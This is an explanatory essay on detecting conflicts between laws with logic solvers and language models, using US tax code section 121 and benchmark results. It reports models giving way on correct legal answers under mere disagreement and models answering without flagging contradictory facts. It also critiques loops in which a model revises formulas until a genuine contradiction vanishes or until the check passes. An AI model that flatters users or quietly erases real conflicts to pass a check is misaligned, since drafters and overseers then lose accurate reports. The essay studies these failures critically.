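In ordinary logic, a contradiction can be used to prove anything. Suppose a statement S and its negation ¬S are both true. Then "S, or the fine is €1 million" is true because S is. But S is also false, so the fine must be €1 million. The same argument proves that the fine is €1. *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages* (Lawsky 2026) contrasts this with legal practice, where an apparent inconsistency only indicates that people need further guidance. A compliance program that ran on contradictory formulas without checking them first could "prove" that any conduct was lawful.

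Ordinary logic also treats "must" as "does". The formula H → T means that every company selling a high-risk system tests it, so the encoding leaves no room for a company that neglects this duty. This causes problems for rules that apply after a violation. Suppose a law requires employers to delete rejected applicants' data within 30 days, and requires any employer that misses the deadline to send the applicant everything it still holds. Another law forbids employers to disclose interview notes. An employer that misses the deadline and still has the notes can't obey both the duty to send everything and the ban on disclosure. But the deletion duty, written as a plain formula, rules out late employers. If the encoder adds a late employer as a fact, the solver reports that it contradicts the deadline and may never report the conflict over the notes.

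Deontic logic, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright put into its modern form in 1951, separates having a duty from fulfilling it. O(T) means that the company has a duty to test, and T means that it does. O(T) and ¬T can then both be true, as they are when a company fails to do the testing the law requires. The encoder can therefore describe a late employer and look for conflicts among the duties it still has. But the standard version assumes that nobody has both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. If Smith is ordered both to open the door and not to open it, the orders contradict that assumption, and every statement follows again. The standard version can therefore detect a conflict between duties, but it can't be used to work out what else the law requires once there is one.

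Exceptions cause a different problem. In ordinary logic, a rule that bans vehicles from a park contradicts a rule that admits ambulances. To prevent this, the encoder has to rewrite the first rule to ban "vehicles other than ambulances", then rewrite it again for fire engines and each further exception. Legislators seldom do this. The congressional tax drafters told Oei and Osofsky that they prefer to add an exception and leave the old words alone.

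The computer scientist Raymond Reiter published default logic, a logic for such rules, in 1980. In it, the ban reads roughly "if something is a vehicle, and nothing establishes that it may enter, conclude that it may not". Adding the ambulance rule then changes the conclusion for ambulances without changing the ban. Ordinary logic can't do this, because adding a statement to it never removes an earlier conclusion. Lawsky (2017) argues in *A Logic for Statutes* that default logic fits tax statutes better than ordinary logic does, and works through section 163 of the US tax code as an example.

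If the rules on red lights and military bases are both defaults and neither outranks the other, Reiter's logic produces two sets of conclusions. The driver must stop in one and must not stop in the other. Defeasible logic, a related family of systems that the philosopher Donald Nute began, usually draws neither conclusion until somebody ranks the rules. A checker built on either system therefore has to look for cases with two conflicting answers or none, rather than for an "unsatisfiable" result.

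Ranking rules can also hide conflicts. Always ranking the specific rule above the general one handles the ambulance correctly and gives the right answer for the hiring priority at the Bureau of Indian Affairs. But it leaves no record that the later statute conflicted with that priority and that the Supreme Court had to decide the question. Someone looking for conflicts should run the check without the ranking first.

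### One home sale, several tax bills

Lawsky's example, section 121 of the US tax code, shows both approaches. According to govinfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code*, a person who sells a home can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from income after owning and living in it for two of the past five years. A married couple filing jointly can exclude up to $500,000 if either spouse has owned the home that long and both have lived there that long. Otherwise, their limit is the sum of what each would get if unmarried. Somebody who has to move early because of a job gets a reduced limit, in proportion to how much of the two years they completed. The reduction applies to the single or the joint limit, "whichever is applicable".

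On the first reading, each spouse in Lawsky's case has a separate limit. The husband can exclude the full $250,000. His wife, who has lived in the house for exactly one year, can exclude 12/24 of that, or $125,000, for a total of $375,000. The Treasury's December 2002 regulation, *Reduced maximum exclusion for taxpayers failing to meet certain requirements* (eCFR), uses this calculation for the same couple.

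On the second reading, the couple starts with the joint limit of $500,000 and reduces that. The text gives some support to this, because the provision on early moves suspends the requirement to have lived in the house for two years, which is the only one the wife fails. But the statute doesn't specify whose time goes into the fraction:

| Time that counts for the couple (at most 24 months each) | Fraction | Limit |
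|---|---|---|
| The wife's, as the shorter | 12/24 | $250,000 |
| The average | 18/24 | $375,000 |
| The husband's, as the longer | 24/24 | $500,000 |

Yadamsuren and colleagues give two figures for the joint reading. They use $500,000 when they describe the case, which is no reduction, and $250,000 in their main results, where the shorter time counts. The second figure follows the statute's reduction more closely, because under the first a couple would lose nothing when one spouse falls short.

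The usual priority rules don't settle which reading is correct. In *SSRN Review & Roundup*, a review of Lawsky's recent article, Marks (2026) explains that Congress enacted section 121 all at once and at a single level of specificity, so neither provision is later or more specific than the other. The Treasury's choice usually benefits taxpayers, so few people have standing to challenge it in court.

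Lawsky encoded both readings for Z3 and compared their results as the couple's circumstances varied. According to Yadamsuren and colleagues, the program also varies two choices the statute leaves open: whether to count days, months or years, and whether to use the shorter, longer or average time. The readings sometimes differed under the shorter and longer times but always agreed under the average. If the spouses have a and b months, each at most 24, the joint reading gives 500,000 × (a + b)/2 ÷ 24, which equals 250,000 × a/24 + 250,000 × b/24, the sum of the separate limits. An encoder who chose the average would therefore have found no inconsistency.

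Some of the conflicts are tiny. Counting in days and using the longer time, one result was $251,027 on the first reading and $251,370 on the second, amounts consistent with spouses who had 366 and 367 qualifying days. If the query requires only that the readings differ, a solver may return a difference of $343 as readily as one of $125,000, so the encoder should ask for a minimum size or for the largest difference. If the shorter time counts and the other spouse qualifies in full, the difference is 250,000 × (1 − m/24) dollars, where m is the shorter time in months. It falls from about $240,000 at one month to zero at two years.

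Z3 found the couples for whom the two readings differ, but only after Lawsky noticed that "whichever is applicable" was ambiguous and wrote both versions. A programmer who followed the Treasury's worksheet would have encoded only the first, and the solver would have had nothing to compare it with.

Catala, a programming language designed for legislation, deals with the ambiguity earlier. Its programs consist of general rules and exceptions, in a version of default logic with explicit priorities, so a programmer who encodes two competing formulas for the couple's limit has to state which one overrides the other to get an answer. Writing law in this form can also expose other mistakes. When Catala's developers encoded the French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's own program.

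Forcing a choice is useful only if the right person makes it. Lawsky argues that Congress, the courts and the agencies should resolve inconsistencies in the law, and that code should represent the law as they have resolved it. If a software company's programmer ranks the two readings, the company has in effect set the couple's tax, and later users of the code may not know that there was a choice. If a congressional drafter tries to write section 121 in Catala before the vote, having to rank the readings reveals the ambiguity while the drafter can still change the words.

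Marks supports using Catala while drafting, but points out that this is easier for a new, self-contained law than for an amendment. To check a three-word change to section 121, the drafter would need a Catala version of the existing section, and amendments that affected more sections would require a Catala version of more of the tax code. Marks also suggests that after enactment, taxpayers and the Treasury could use the program to decide where guidance is most urgent.

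### Where the certainty ends

A solver's "unsatisfiable" result proves that the formulas can't all be true together, but the formulas can fail to match the law in several ways. Vague terms are the most familiar cause. Padye (2024), in *AI-Driven Statutory Reasoning via Software Engineering Methods*, points out that automated reasoning about statutes assumes the facts are clearly known and leaves aside the interpretation of ambiguous terms. Someone encoding Colorado's law can write M for "the software materially influenced the decision." The solver can set M to true or false, but it can't determine whether a ranking that a recruiter glanced at materially influenced the decision.

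The problem is harder when two laws use similar vague terms. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation both attach consequences to a "substantial modification", but test for it differently. If the encoder uses one letter for both, the encoding rules out a robot whose retraining is substantial under only one law, so the solver misses that divergence. If the encoder uses two unrelated letters, the solver treats every combination as possible, including some that no real machine could produce. The encoder therefore has to describe exactly how the two tests relate, which is the legal work that the solver was supposed to save.

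Leaving background law out of an encoding causes both missed conflicts and false alarms. A solver can find the conflict between Korea's opium and narcotics penalties only if the encoding states that opium is a narcotic drug. That fact is in the definitions of the Narcotics Control Act, which refer to a government decree for some other drugs. An and colleagues mapped such references and found 339,666 links among 192,974 articles of Korean law. Without the right links, the solver treats "opium" and "narcotic drug" as unrelated terms and misses the conflict. A missing exception causes a false alarm. For example, California's privacy law appears to contradict the state's record-keeping rules if the encoder leaves out the privacy law's exemption for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation. Missing dates also cause errors. Formula 1 in the bias example has no start date, so it would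 apply the AI Act's duty to a seller of hiring software today, although that duty begins in December 2027.

Encoders also make plain mistakes. Yadamsuren and colleagues, who had a language model draft their encoding of section 121, later found four in it. The program contained only one of the two readings, so it couldn't detect the inconsistency it was meant to find. It reduced the exclusion for people who moved for a job even if they had already met the two-year test. It let one spouse's history count for both. And it based the reduction only on how long the seller had lived in the house, ignoring the time since the seller's last tax-free home sale. A single seller who had lived in a house for two years but had used the exclusion on another house nine months earlier would have got a limit of $250,000 instead of $93,750.

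A program with mistakes like these can run without an error message. The researchers found the mistakes by comparing the program with Lawsky's code, and reported that the corrected version matched Lawsky's results. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had used the same code to make the corrections.

A technique from software testing can catch such mistakes without a second program. Padye suggests changing a clause of a statute and looking for an example whose outcome changes as a result. The same method works on an encoding. If deleting the formula for the time since the last sale changes no test result, either there are too few tests or the formula doesn't have the effect it should. This method can't reveal a clause that the encoder left out, but a lawyer can check for one by matching each clause of the statute to a formula.

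Nobody yet knows what share of conflicts this method finds. Lawsky and Yadamsuren and colleagues both ran their programs on an inconsistency they already knew about, in one section of one statute, so their results don't measure recall on a whole body of law. Precision is easier to control because a reported conflict comes with something to inspect. A lawyer can compare the couple that Z3 returned, or the four formulas in an unsat core, with the text of the law in an afternoon. When the solver finds no conflict, there is no such short list to check, and a missed conflict could result from an error in any formula or from a law that nobody encoded.

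## Asking language models to find conflicts

A solver compares formulas, so somebody has to translate the laws into formulas first. A large language model, a program that learns from a lot of text to answer questions in ordinary language, can work on the statutes directly. A drafter can paste in the clinic's two rules on scans and ask whether anyone could comply with both, but has to know which two rules to paste. Checking whole bodies of law therefore takes two steps, finding the pairs that might conflict and judging each pair, and models can fail at either.

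### Choosing among three billion pairs

An and colleagues searched for conflicts among 79,615 articles of Korean law. Any two could conflict, so there are about 3.2 billion pairs to check. Checking one pair a second would take about a hundred years, and running many copies of the program at once would shorten that without lowering the cost. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RegDivergence-101* that a small model judged 101 short pairs for about ten cents. At that price, checking the Korean pairs would cost about $3 million. A model that wrongly flagged only one pair in a thousand would also raise about three million false alarms.

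Checkers therefore use a search step to pick the pairs. Usually, a smaller model converts each article into a list of several hundred numbers, which act like coordinates on a map. Researchers train this model to put texts on similar subjects close together. The program then compares each article only with its nearest neighbours. With fifty neighbours per article, the Korean collection yields at most four million pairs.

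One problem for this kind of search is that legal provisions on different subjects can have nearly identical wording. Article 60 of Korea's Narcotics Control Act punishes people who use narcotic drugs, and Article 58-2 punishes people who give cannabis to minors. Only Article 60 conflicts with the Criminal Act's article on ingesting opium. In An and colleagues' example, a search that starts from the opium article returns Article 58-2 and misses Article 60.

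The other problem is that articles often rely on definitions elsewhere. The Korean article on murdering a hostage refers to "the crime as prescribed in Article 324-2" instead of describing hostage-taking. The search model's input is only the article's own text, so it places the article badly. The opium conflict has the same problem because it depends on the definition of narcotic drugs.

An and colleagues tested several search methods on 89 articles that averaged 1.69 conflicts each, none of which the programs had seen before. Similarity search placed 41% of the conflicting articles among its first fifty results. Keyword matching did better, at 49%. Adding a slower model that compares each candidate directly with the original article raised the figure to 58%.

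Their own system, GReX, also follows citations between articles, so its information about Article 60 includes the definition of narcotic drugs. In addition, it uses conflicts that lawyers already know about. For example, if the program flags a possible conflict between the article on ingesting opium and the one on possessing it, and lawyers have already recorded a conflict between the possession article and Article 60, the program adds Article 60 to its candidates.

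GReX found 35% of the conflicting articles in its first five results, 50% in its first ten and 77% in its first fifty. Since each article has fewer than two conflicts, a list of fifty contains about 1.3 real ones on average, and someone has to reject the other 48 or 49.

The known conflicts account for most of the improvement. Following citations raised the share in the first fifty only from 58% to 59%, though it helped more at the top of the list. Using known conflicts alone raised the share to 75%. Nobody has a list of known conflicts for a new AI law, so 59% is probably the better guide to how well such a search would work for its drafters. An and colleagues also left out conflicts between definitions, such as the two meanings of "safety component" in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

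Another test of legal search gave worse results. In *Clash-of-Leges*, Italiani, Moro and Ragazzi deleted the citations from Italian provisions and had programs search 20,000 articles for the ones cited. The best method put the right article in its first ten results about a quarter of the time.

Newer systems also use language models to improve the search. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies the staff policies of a local government and of the University of South Florida. A clause such as "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about leave, overtime or purchasing, so a model wrote a sentence in front of each clause to explain what the clause does and whom it covers. At the university, this raised the share of conflicts with a correct clause in the first twenty results from 74% to 98%. For the local government, the share rose only from 80% to 81%.

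A second technique had a larger effect on the local government's figure, raising it to 88%. For each clause, a model wrote a contradictory one, and the program also searched for real text that resembled the invented clause. For example, if a clause forbids leave in an employee's last two weeks, the program looks for text like "employees may take leave in their last two weeks".

Search by similarity is better at finding overlaps than contradictions, because two incompatible duties may not resemble each other the way two copies of one duty do. *Policy Central* (2026) describes a checker for police policies whose search found 85% of the redundant pairs but only 57% of the conflicting ones. Trying eight models as the judge changed the overall result by only about 12 percentage points, so the checker would probably gain more from a better search than from a better judge.

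### Judging a pair from the Italian Constitutional Court

Italiani and colleagues built their test from rulings of Italy's Constitutional Court, which decides whether laws are compatible with the constitution and, in many cases, whether regional laws are compatible with national ones. They labeled a pair of provisions a conflict if the Court had found the two incompatible and harmless if it had rejected the challenge. They gave each model both texts, in Italian or in a machine translation into English, and had it answer yes or no. The published percentages imply that 80 of the 127 pairs in the test set were conflicts and 47 were harmless.

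| Model | Language | Conflicts found (of 80) | Harmless pairs flagged (of 47) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Italian | 33 | 4 | 89% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | English | 26 | 4 | 87% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Italian | 30 | 2 | 94% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | English | 40 | 6 | 87% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B, with extra training | English | 59 | 10 | 86% | 74% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had no training on such cases, were right about 87–94% of the pairs they flagged but found only 33–50% of the conflicts. Gemma, a much smaller model, found more after training on 1,010 of the Italian pairs.

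The precision is high largely because most of the pairs were conflicts. A program that flagged every pair would have a precision of 63% and a recall of 100%. Researchers often combine the two figures in a score called F1, which is low if either of them is low. That program would have an F1 of 77%, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 47% and 63%, and the trained Gemma model reached only 79%.

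Some of the missed conflicts may be specific to constitutional law. Italiani and colleagues found that models were better at finding conflicts with ordinary national laws than with the constitution, because a constitutional article often doesn't state the reason for the conflict. For example, a tax concession can breach the principle of equality even if the two texts contain no opposing words. The AI Act and the GDPR are both detailed regulations, so a model might find more of the conflicts between them.

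The Chinese collection that Liu and Tan use is larger, with 6,995 provisions, but it has a different weakness. Of its 696 test items, 452 share both the higher law and the expert's correction with an item in the training data. A model can therefore score well by learning which kind of conflict usually goes with a certain higher law, without comparing the two texts. Liu and Tan also report results for the other 244 items, where their method still beats the comparison model. Its overall advantage is small, about one percentage point. When they reused the trained model to search for the relevant higher law, its first result was right 21 percentage points less often, so training a model to judge pairs may make it worse at searching.

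Most legislatures don't have a thousand labelled conflicts to train a model on. *Detection of Contradictions and Inconsistencies in Regulatory Documents using Prompt-Engineering* instead tests seven models with three versions of written instructions on companies' real internal rules. The best result, an F1 score of 0.851, came from instructions with 26 detailed rules, while a model trained on labelled examples scored 0.862. Careful instructions can therefore work almost as well as training, at least when the pairs to compare have already been chosen.

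### The false alarms in two whole laws

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 has 113 articles and the GDPR has 99, which makes 11,187 pairs. If 20 of them conflict and a drafter gives every pair to DeepSeek-R1 in English, then at the rates from the Italian test, the model would find 10 of the conflicts and miss the other 10. It would also wrongly flag 6 out of every 47 harmless pairs, or about 13%, which gives about 1,400 false alarms among the 11,167 harmless pairs. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would mark a real conflict. At ten minutes per flag, a lawyer would need about six weeks to check them all.

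The 13% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 47 pairs. The true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 25%, which would mean about 700 to 2,800 false alarms.

Random pairs should produce far fewer false alarms, though. For every harmless pair in the Italian test, somebody had argued before the Constitutional Court that the two provisions were incompatible. Most pairs from the AI Act and the GDPR don't look incompatible at all. For example, the GDPR article that repeals the 1995 data protection directive and the AI Act article on a database of high-risk systems cover different subjects, so a model should easily recognize that they don't conflict.

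Suppose instead that one pair in twenty, about 560 in all, covers the same subject, and that a search step picks out exactly those pairs. The same model would then raise about 70 false alarms, and about one flag in eight would point to a real conflict. If the search step missed the same share of conflicts as the one in the police checker, the model would find about six of the 20 conflicts instead of ten.

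Real conflicts are rare even among pairs that a search has selected. *CaseFacts* (2026) describes a dataset of legal claims from US court decisions. Its developers sampled pairs of claims to find the levels of similarity at which contradictions were most likely, then had a language model check the 199,203 pairs at those levels. The model identified 1,946 contradictions, or about 1%. A test set in which most pairs conflict, like the Italian and Chinese ones, therefore shows little about how many false alarms a drafter would face.

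### What newer models change

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 date from 2024 and early 2025. Sami and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.1, from late 2025, on the whole task. They planted 100 contradictions in the local government's 100 policy documents, about half within a single document and half between two. The documents contain about 1.5 million pairs of clauses. The search step cut these to about 31,000, and a small model cut those to 490 candidates, which included 92 of the 100 planted contradictions.

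GPT-5.1 then judged the candidates. Given only the two clauses, it confirmed 81 planted contradictions and wrongly flagged 29 harmless pairs. Given the five clauses before and after each one as well, it confirmed 76 and wrongly flagged five. Policies often state a rule in one sentence and its exception in the next, so a clause on its own can seem to contradict another when it doesn't.

Including the surrounding text seems to reduce false alarms more than using a newer model does. Without that text, GPT-5.1 flagged 29 of 214 harmless candidates, or 14%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1's 13% on the Italian pairs. With the surrounding text, GPT-5.1's rate fell to 2%. The comparison between the models is rough because the two tests use different documents.

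Applied to the AI Act and the GDPR, with the same assumed 20 conflicts, these rates give:

| Pairs that reach the judge | Judge | Conflicts found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11,187 | DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | About 1,400 | 0.7% |
| 560 related pairs | DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | About 70 | 13% |
| 560 related pairs | GPT-5.1 with surrounding text | About 11 | About 13 | 46% |

The last row describes a usable tool, since a lawyer could check 24 flags in an afternoon, but the results are probably too optimistic. Sami and colleagues wrote the contradictions themselves, and real ones may be less clear. They also did not count a flag as false if it paired a planted clause with a clause other than its intended partner. And five neighbouring clauses are not always enough in law, where the exception may be in another chapter or statute. For example, the exemption that reconciles California's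 privacy law with its record-keeping rules is in only one of the two laws.

The models found 82–94% of the planted contradictions within one local government document but only 55–59% of those between two documents. Layers of regulation are separate documents almost by definition, so the table uses the lower range.

Giving a model a whole document and asking for its contradictions worked badly. Two other models, from Mistral and Meta, found more than 90% of the planted contradictions, but fewer than 14% of their flags were right. Letting the judge search for more material on its own lowered the F1 score on the local government's policies from 0.84 to 0.69, partly because the extra text gave the model reasons to dismiss real conflicts.

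### Contradictions that nobody planted

Sami and colleagues also ran their system on real documents without planted errors, which few researchers do. They cite a review of 46 studies, which found that 87% of the conflicts used for testing were artificial. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, for example, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues altered real contracts to produce more than 7,500 with planted discrepancies.

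In 27 volumes of the US Defense Department's rules on civilian staff, the system found 30 candidate contradictions, of which two remained after a vote among four models and a check by hand. Precision before the vote was therefore about 7%, far below the 94% on planted contradictions, though the system had still narrowed about three million possible pairs of clauses to 30. The number of contradictions it missed is unknown because nobody has read all the pairs.

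One of the two is a clear contradiction. One volume puts people on a re-employment list ahead of military spouses for a job, and another requires the manager to select a military spouse who is among the best qualified. If one candidate of each kind applies, the manager cannot follow both rules.

The university's regulations contained three more conflicts. In one, a regulation lets the university dismiss employees without permanent status and gives them no right to file a grievance, while another lets them file one if the university has misapplied a regulation. These conflict for anyone whose dismissal broke a regulation. Another pair requires two different forms for the same discrimination report. An employee could fill in both, so by the test of joint compliance this is closer to an overlap, though still worth fixing. Whether the model labels a pair a conflict depends on the definition in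 its instructions, and a checker's list of "conflicts" will mix overlaps with contradictions unless somebody sorts them afterwards.

### Thresholds, silence and wrong references

Wu and colleagues tested finer distinctions, using 101 pairs that compare requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with those of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) on the same topic. For each pair, the model had to decide whether the agencies agree, whether they diverge, or whether one is silent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from late 2025, labelled 84% of the pairs correctly. Its average F1 score over the three labels was 0.83, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 0.91. It was best at recognising agreement and worst at recognising silence.

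In this test, the label "diverge" covers both divergence and contradiction as defined earlier. The FDA recommends that companies follow gene therapy patients for 15 years, while the EMA sets the period case by case. A company that follows its patients for 15 years may well satisfy both. Anyone using the labels would also need to ask whether one course of action can meet both requirements.

The pairs were also easier than those a drafter would face, because published comparisons or the researchers had already matched them by topic. The two people who labelled them work on software for the drug industry and have no formal credentials in drug regulation, though they agreed on 91 of the 101 pairs.

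A more structured method did worse, scoring 0.66. It reduced each requirement to a few fields, such as who must act and how strong the duty is, before comparing the two. In the gene therapy pair, it labeled both requirements "recommended", so it reported agreement and missed that one specified 15 years and the other a case-by-case period.

Language models also have trouble with wrong references, like the section numbers that FMCSA swapped. Bang, Fielding and colleagues (2026), in *ContractScrub*, had experienced lawyers write contracts with misused defined terms, incorrect references and inconsistent language. Only one leading model reached an average recall of 0.75 across the types of error. The paper's ICML abstract gives a threshold of 0.60 instead, probably from an earlier round of tests. Extra training raised the score on *ContractScrub* from 40.9 to 56.3 in *Thomson* (2026), a technical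 report on models for professional work. Wrong references between two statutes are probably harder to find, since a contract is a single document that contains its own definitions.

### Answers that change

A drafter who asks a model about the same pair twice may get different answers. Wu and colleagues had a model label 36 of their pairs again, and the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. If the 36 pairs had the same mix of labels as the full set, the answers matched for about seven pairs in ten. Two people reached a kappa of 0.85 on the full set, even though they worked from different instructions.

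Total scores can hide such changes. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compares models' answers about contracts under two conditions, and finds that correct answers lost under one condition can cancel out those gained. In one contract, a model from the Qwen family first recognised that the text restricts the parties' use of confidential information, then reported that the contract doesn't mention the subject. A stable average doesn't help a legislature much if the list of conflicts differs each time. Running the check several times and keeping the pairs that come up repeatedly, or having several models vote, as Sami and colleagues did, removes some of the noise but also drops conflicts that the models notice only occasionally.

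A model's conclusion can also depend on how the user words the question and responds to the answer. *LLMs in Court* tested older versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA and found that minor changes to a prompt could materially affect their legal conclusions. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* tested what happens when the user disputes a correct answer without giving any legal reason. One model ranked second-safest in a standard test of whether models give way to people who claim authority, but kept its answer on fewer than 7% of items under repeated pressure. It abandoned most of its correct answers after ordinary disagreement, before anyone claimed to be a lawyer. A drafter who doesn't want to find a conflict may therefore get the model to withdraw a correct warning by replying "surely these are compatible".

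Models may also fail to mention a conflict unless asked about it. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested six recent models on US tax cases with contradictory facts. When asked to calculate the tax, the strongest models gave the answer to the original, consistent case without any warning. When asked to check the same facts, they reported the contradiction. Adding a request to check the input before answering made all six more likely to withhold an answer, with little loss of accuracy on consistent cases. The study tested contradictions between facts, not laws, but an employer who asks a chatbot how long to keep job applications could likewise get an answer that doesn't mention a conflict between laws.

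There is some evidence that AI assistants can overlook data protection law when asked about the AI Act. One question in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) was when Article 10(5) of the Act, as it stood before the AI Omnibus, lets a provider use special category data to look for bias, and what safeguards apply. Of 48 answers, 36 failed the criterion on compliance with data protection law. An answer can list the strict access controls that the AI Act requires without telling the provider that the GDPR also applies, so a company that followed it completely could still breach the GDPR.

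## Language models that translate law into logic

Language models can give different answers on different runs, and solvers need formulas that are slow to write by hand. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, point out that one section of tax law takes hours to convert into code, and that the French tax code has about 3,500 pages. Several groups therefore have a model translate the law into formulas, a solver search the formulas for conflicts, and a person compare the formulas behind each conflict with the legal text.

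### An inconsistency the researchers already knew

Yadamsuren and colleagues tested this method on section 121 of the US tax code, where the phrase "whichever is applicable" allows two different tax-free limits for some couples who sell a home. They first had GPT-4o look for the inconsistency in the text, running three prompts once each on the ordinary ChatGPT website. GPT-4o missed the known problem when asked for any inconsistencies, and missed it again when the prompt added that two of the rules sometimes give different outcomes. It found the problem only when a prompt quoted "whichever is applicable" and asked whether the phrase was inconsistent. Adding a version of the section in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, didn't improve the results.

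The published success rate of 33% overstates GPT-4o's ability to find a conflict, since the successful prompt already included its location. The evaluator may have been too strict in marking one answer as a miss. That answer described an unclear fit between the reduction for early moves and the limits for joint filers, which is close to the real problem. The researchers didn't score every conflict that GPT-4o proposed, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

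GPT-4o had drafted the Prolog program, and the researchers fed error messages back until it ran. The draft lacked one of the two readings until the researchers, with help from GPT-5, compared it with Lawsky's code. The corrected program flags the couple in Lawsky's example every time, but any such program gives the same result whenever it runs on the same facts, so the uncorrected one missed the conflict every time.

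The program also searched for other couples and found one in which both spouses had owned and lived in the home for ten years, but one had used the exclusion on another house 23 months earlier. The two readings gave this couple limits of $489,583 and $479,167. People had already put both readings into the program, so it was finding new couples affected by a known inconsistency, though Yadamsuren and colleagues call this autonomous detection.

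The experiment shows that a model can help encode this kind of ambiguity, and that the program can then work out whom it affects. It is very weak evidence that the method can find unknown inconsistencies, because the researchers started with both readings and a correct program. Even without this help, one success would prove little, since a method that finds only one conflict in five has a 20% chance of finding the first one it is tested on. A better test would give encoders fifty sections, including some that Congress later corrected, without telling them which ones. Yadamsuren and colleagues leave the search for unknown inconsistencies to future work.

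Models might be more useful for listing the plausible readings of each phrase. An encoder could include all of them and make the choice of reading for each phrase a variable for the solver. Ten phrases with two readings each give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a lawyer to compare but few for a solver.

### How often the translation is right

Lorenzo and colleagues tested how well models translate 89 provisions of French tax and benefit law into Catala, a programming language for legislation. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, wrote grammatically valid code for 79 provisions when the prompt included sixteen worked examples, but for only two when it included none. Valid code can still encode the wrong rule. On a measure of overlap with code written by people, GPT-4.1 scored 52%, and smaller models with extra training reached up to 61%. These scores are somewhat too low, since a model lost points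 for writing "up to 30 April" where the human version had "before 1 May". The researchers didn't run the code on test cases, so the share that gives correct results is unknown.

Some of the errors would affect a search for conflicts. One model left out an exception, which can make compatible rules seem to conflict. Models also added start and end dates that were not in the provision. A false end date can hide a conflict by making it seem that two rules never apply at the same time.

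Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had GPT-4.1 translate into Prolog twenty traffic rules from German court decisions about the solid white line on a road. The model got 12 right from the ordinary wording, 11 from a simplified, logic-like English version, and 15 when the prompt led it through steps such as identifying who must do what and describing the scene on the road. With only twenty rules, a difference of three or four could be chance. In one mistake, a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* turning left became a lane for traffic doing both. The translations also didn't consistently specify which of two conflicting rules takes priority. That is a serious defect in a driverless car, but it matters less in a search for conflicts, because ranking the rules can hide conflicts between them.

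Newer models do much better, at least on texts that are easier to translate. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn 26 tax forms and their instructions into programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They used one set of tax returns to find and fix mistakes in the programs, then tested the programs on other returns that accountants had written. The table shows the share of returns for 2025 on which every line was correct.

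| Model | Model calculates the return itself, with web search | Program, first attempt | Program after general debugging | Program after line-by-line repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

All three models did better with a repaired program than when they calculated the return themselves, and GPT-6 made no mistakes on the test returns. Those returns used only about 73% of the programs' branches, the alternative paths for different kinds of taxpayer, so the other branches may still contain mistakes. Forms are also easier to translate than statutes, because the tax authority has already chosen among the possible readings and written out the steps for ordinary taxpayers. That choice hides ambiguities in the statute, as in the Treasury's worksheet for home sales.

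Translation errors add up when a conflict depends on several formulas, like the four in the example about bias tests. If a model gets each formula right 75% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right about 32% of the time. At 95% per formula, that rises to about 81%. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning with models and solvers, identifies translation as the main bottleneck. Some encodings lacked an assumption the solver needed to reach the expected conclusion, while others included assumptions the text didn't support.

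### A loop that can erase real conflicts

*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* describes a system in which a language model translates legal provisions into formulas for the solver Z3. The system treats a contradiction in the formulas as a translation error and has a model revise them until the contradiction is gone. Its developers tested it on 87 cases in which Taiwan's financial regulator had penalized companies. For each case, a model retrieved the relevant provisions from a collection of 75 laws and translated them. Human reviewers judged 75 of the 87 translations (86.2%) correct on the first attempt.

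The assumption is a reasonable first guess, because models often make mistakes, contradictory formulas were among the common errors in this test, and the regulator had already applied these laws. But the system never tests it. In the clinic example, Law A requires the clinic to delete a scan within 30 days, Law B requires it to keep the scan for a year, and d is the day of deletion.

| Round | Formula for Law A | Formula for Law B | Solver's result |
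|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d ≤ 30 | d ≥ 365 | Unsatisfiable |
| 2 | d ≤ 30, unless another law requires the clinic to keep the scan | d ≥ 365 | Satisfiable, for example d = 365 |

The translation in the first round was correct. In the second, the model added an exception that looks plausible because many laws contain one like it, but Law A doesn't. A clinic that relied on this result would keep the scan 335 days longer than Law A allows, and the drafter who could have fixed the conflict would never learn about it.

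A safer loop would revise formulas only to match the text:

1. A model encodes each law without access to the other.
2. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the program places each formula in the unsat core (the formulas that contradict one another) next to the provision it came from.
3. A reviewer who has the full law, but not the solver's result, decides whether each formula is correct.
4. The model corrects a formula only if specific words in the law support the change, and the solver runs again.
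5. If all the formulas are correct, the program reports a conflict and leaves them as they are.

In the clinic's case, the reviewer would find no exception in Law A and reject the second version. The reviewer needs to see the whole law because a real exception may be in another section.

*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* has a second loop with a similar weakness. It adds the facts of a case and the assumption that the company owes no penalty. The solver should then return "unsatisfiable", since the regulator did impose a penalty. If the solver finds no contradiction, the model revises the formulas until the solver finds one, so the final result isn't independent evidence that the company broke the law. Contradictory formulas would also pass this check, because they are unsatisfiable whether or not the company owes a penalty. In a later test of which changes would make a case lawful, the combined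 system scored 100% and the model alone 33%, but the combined system's perfect score was guaranteed because the solver's own results were used as the correct answers.

### What a small trusted checker guarantees

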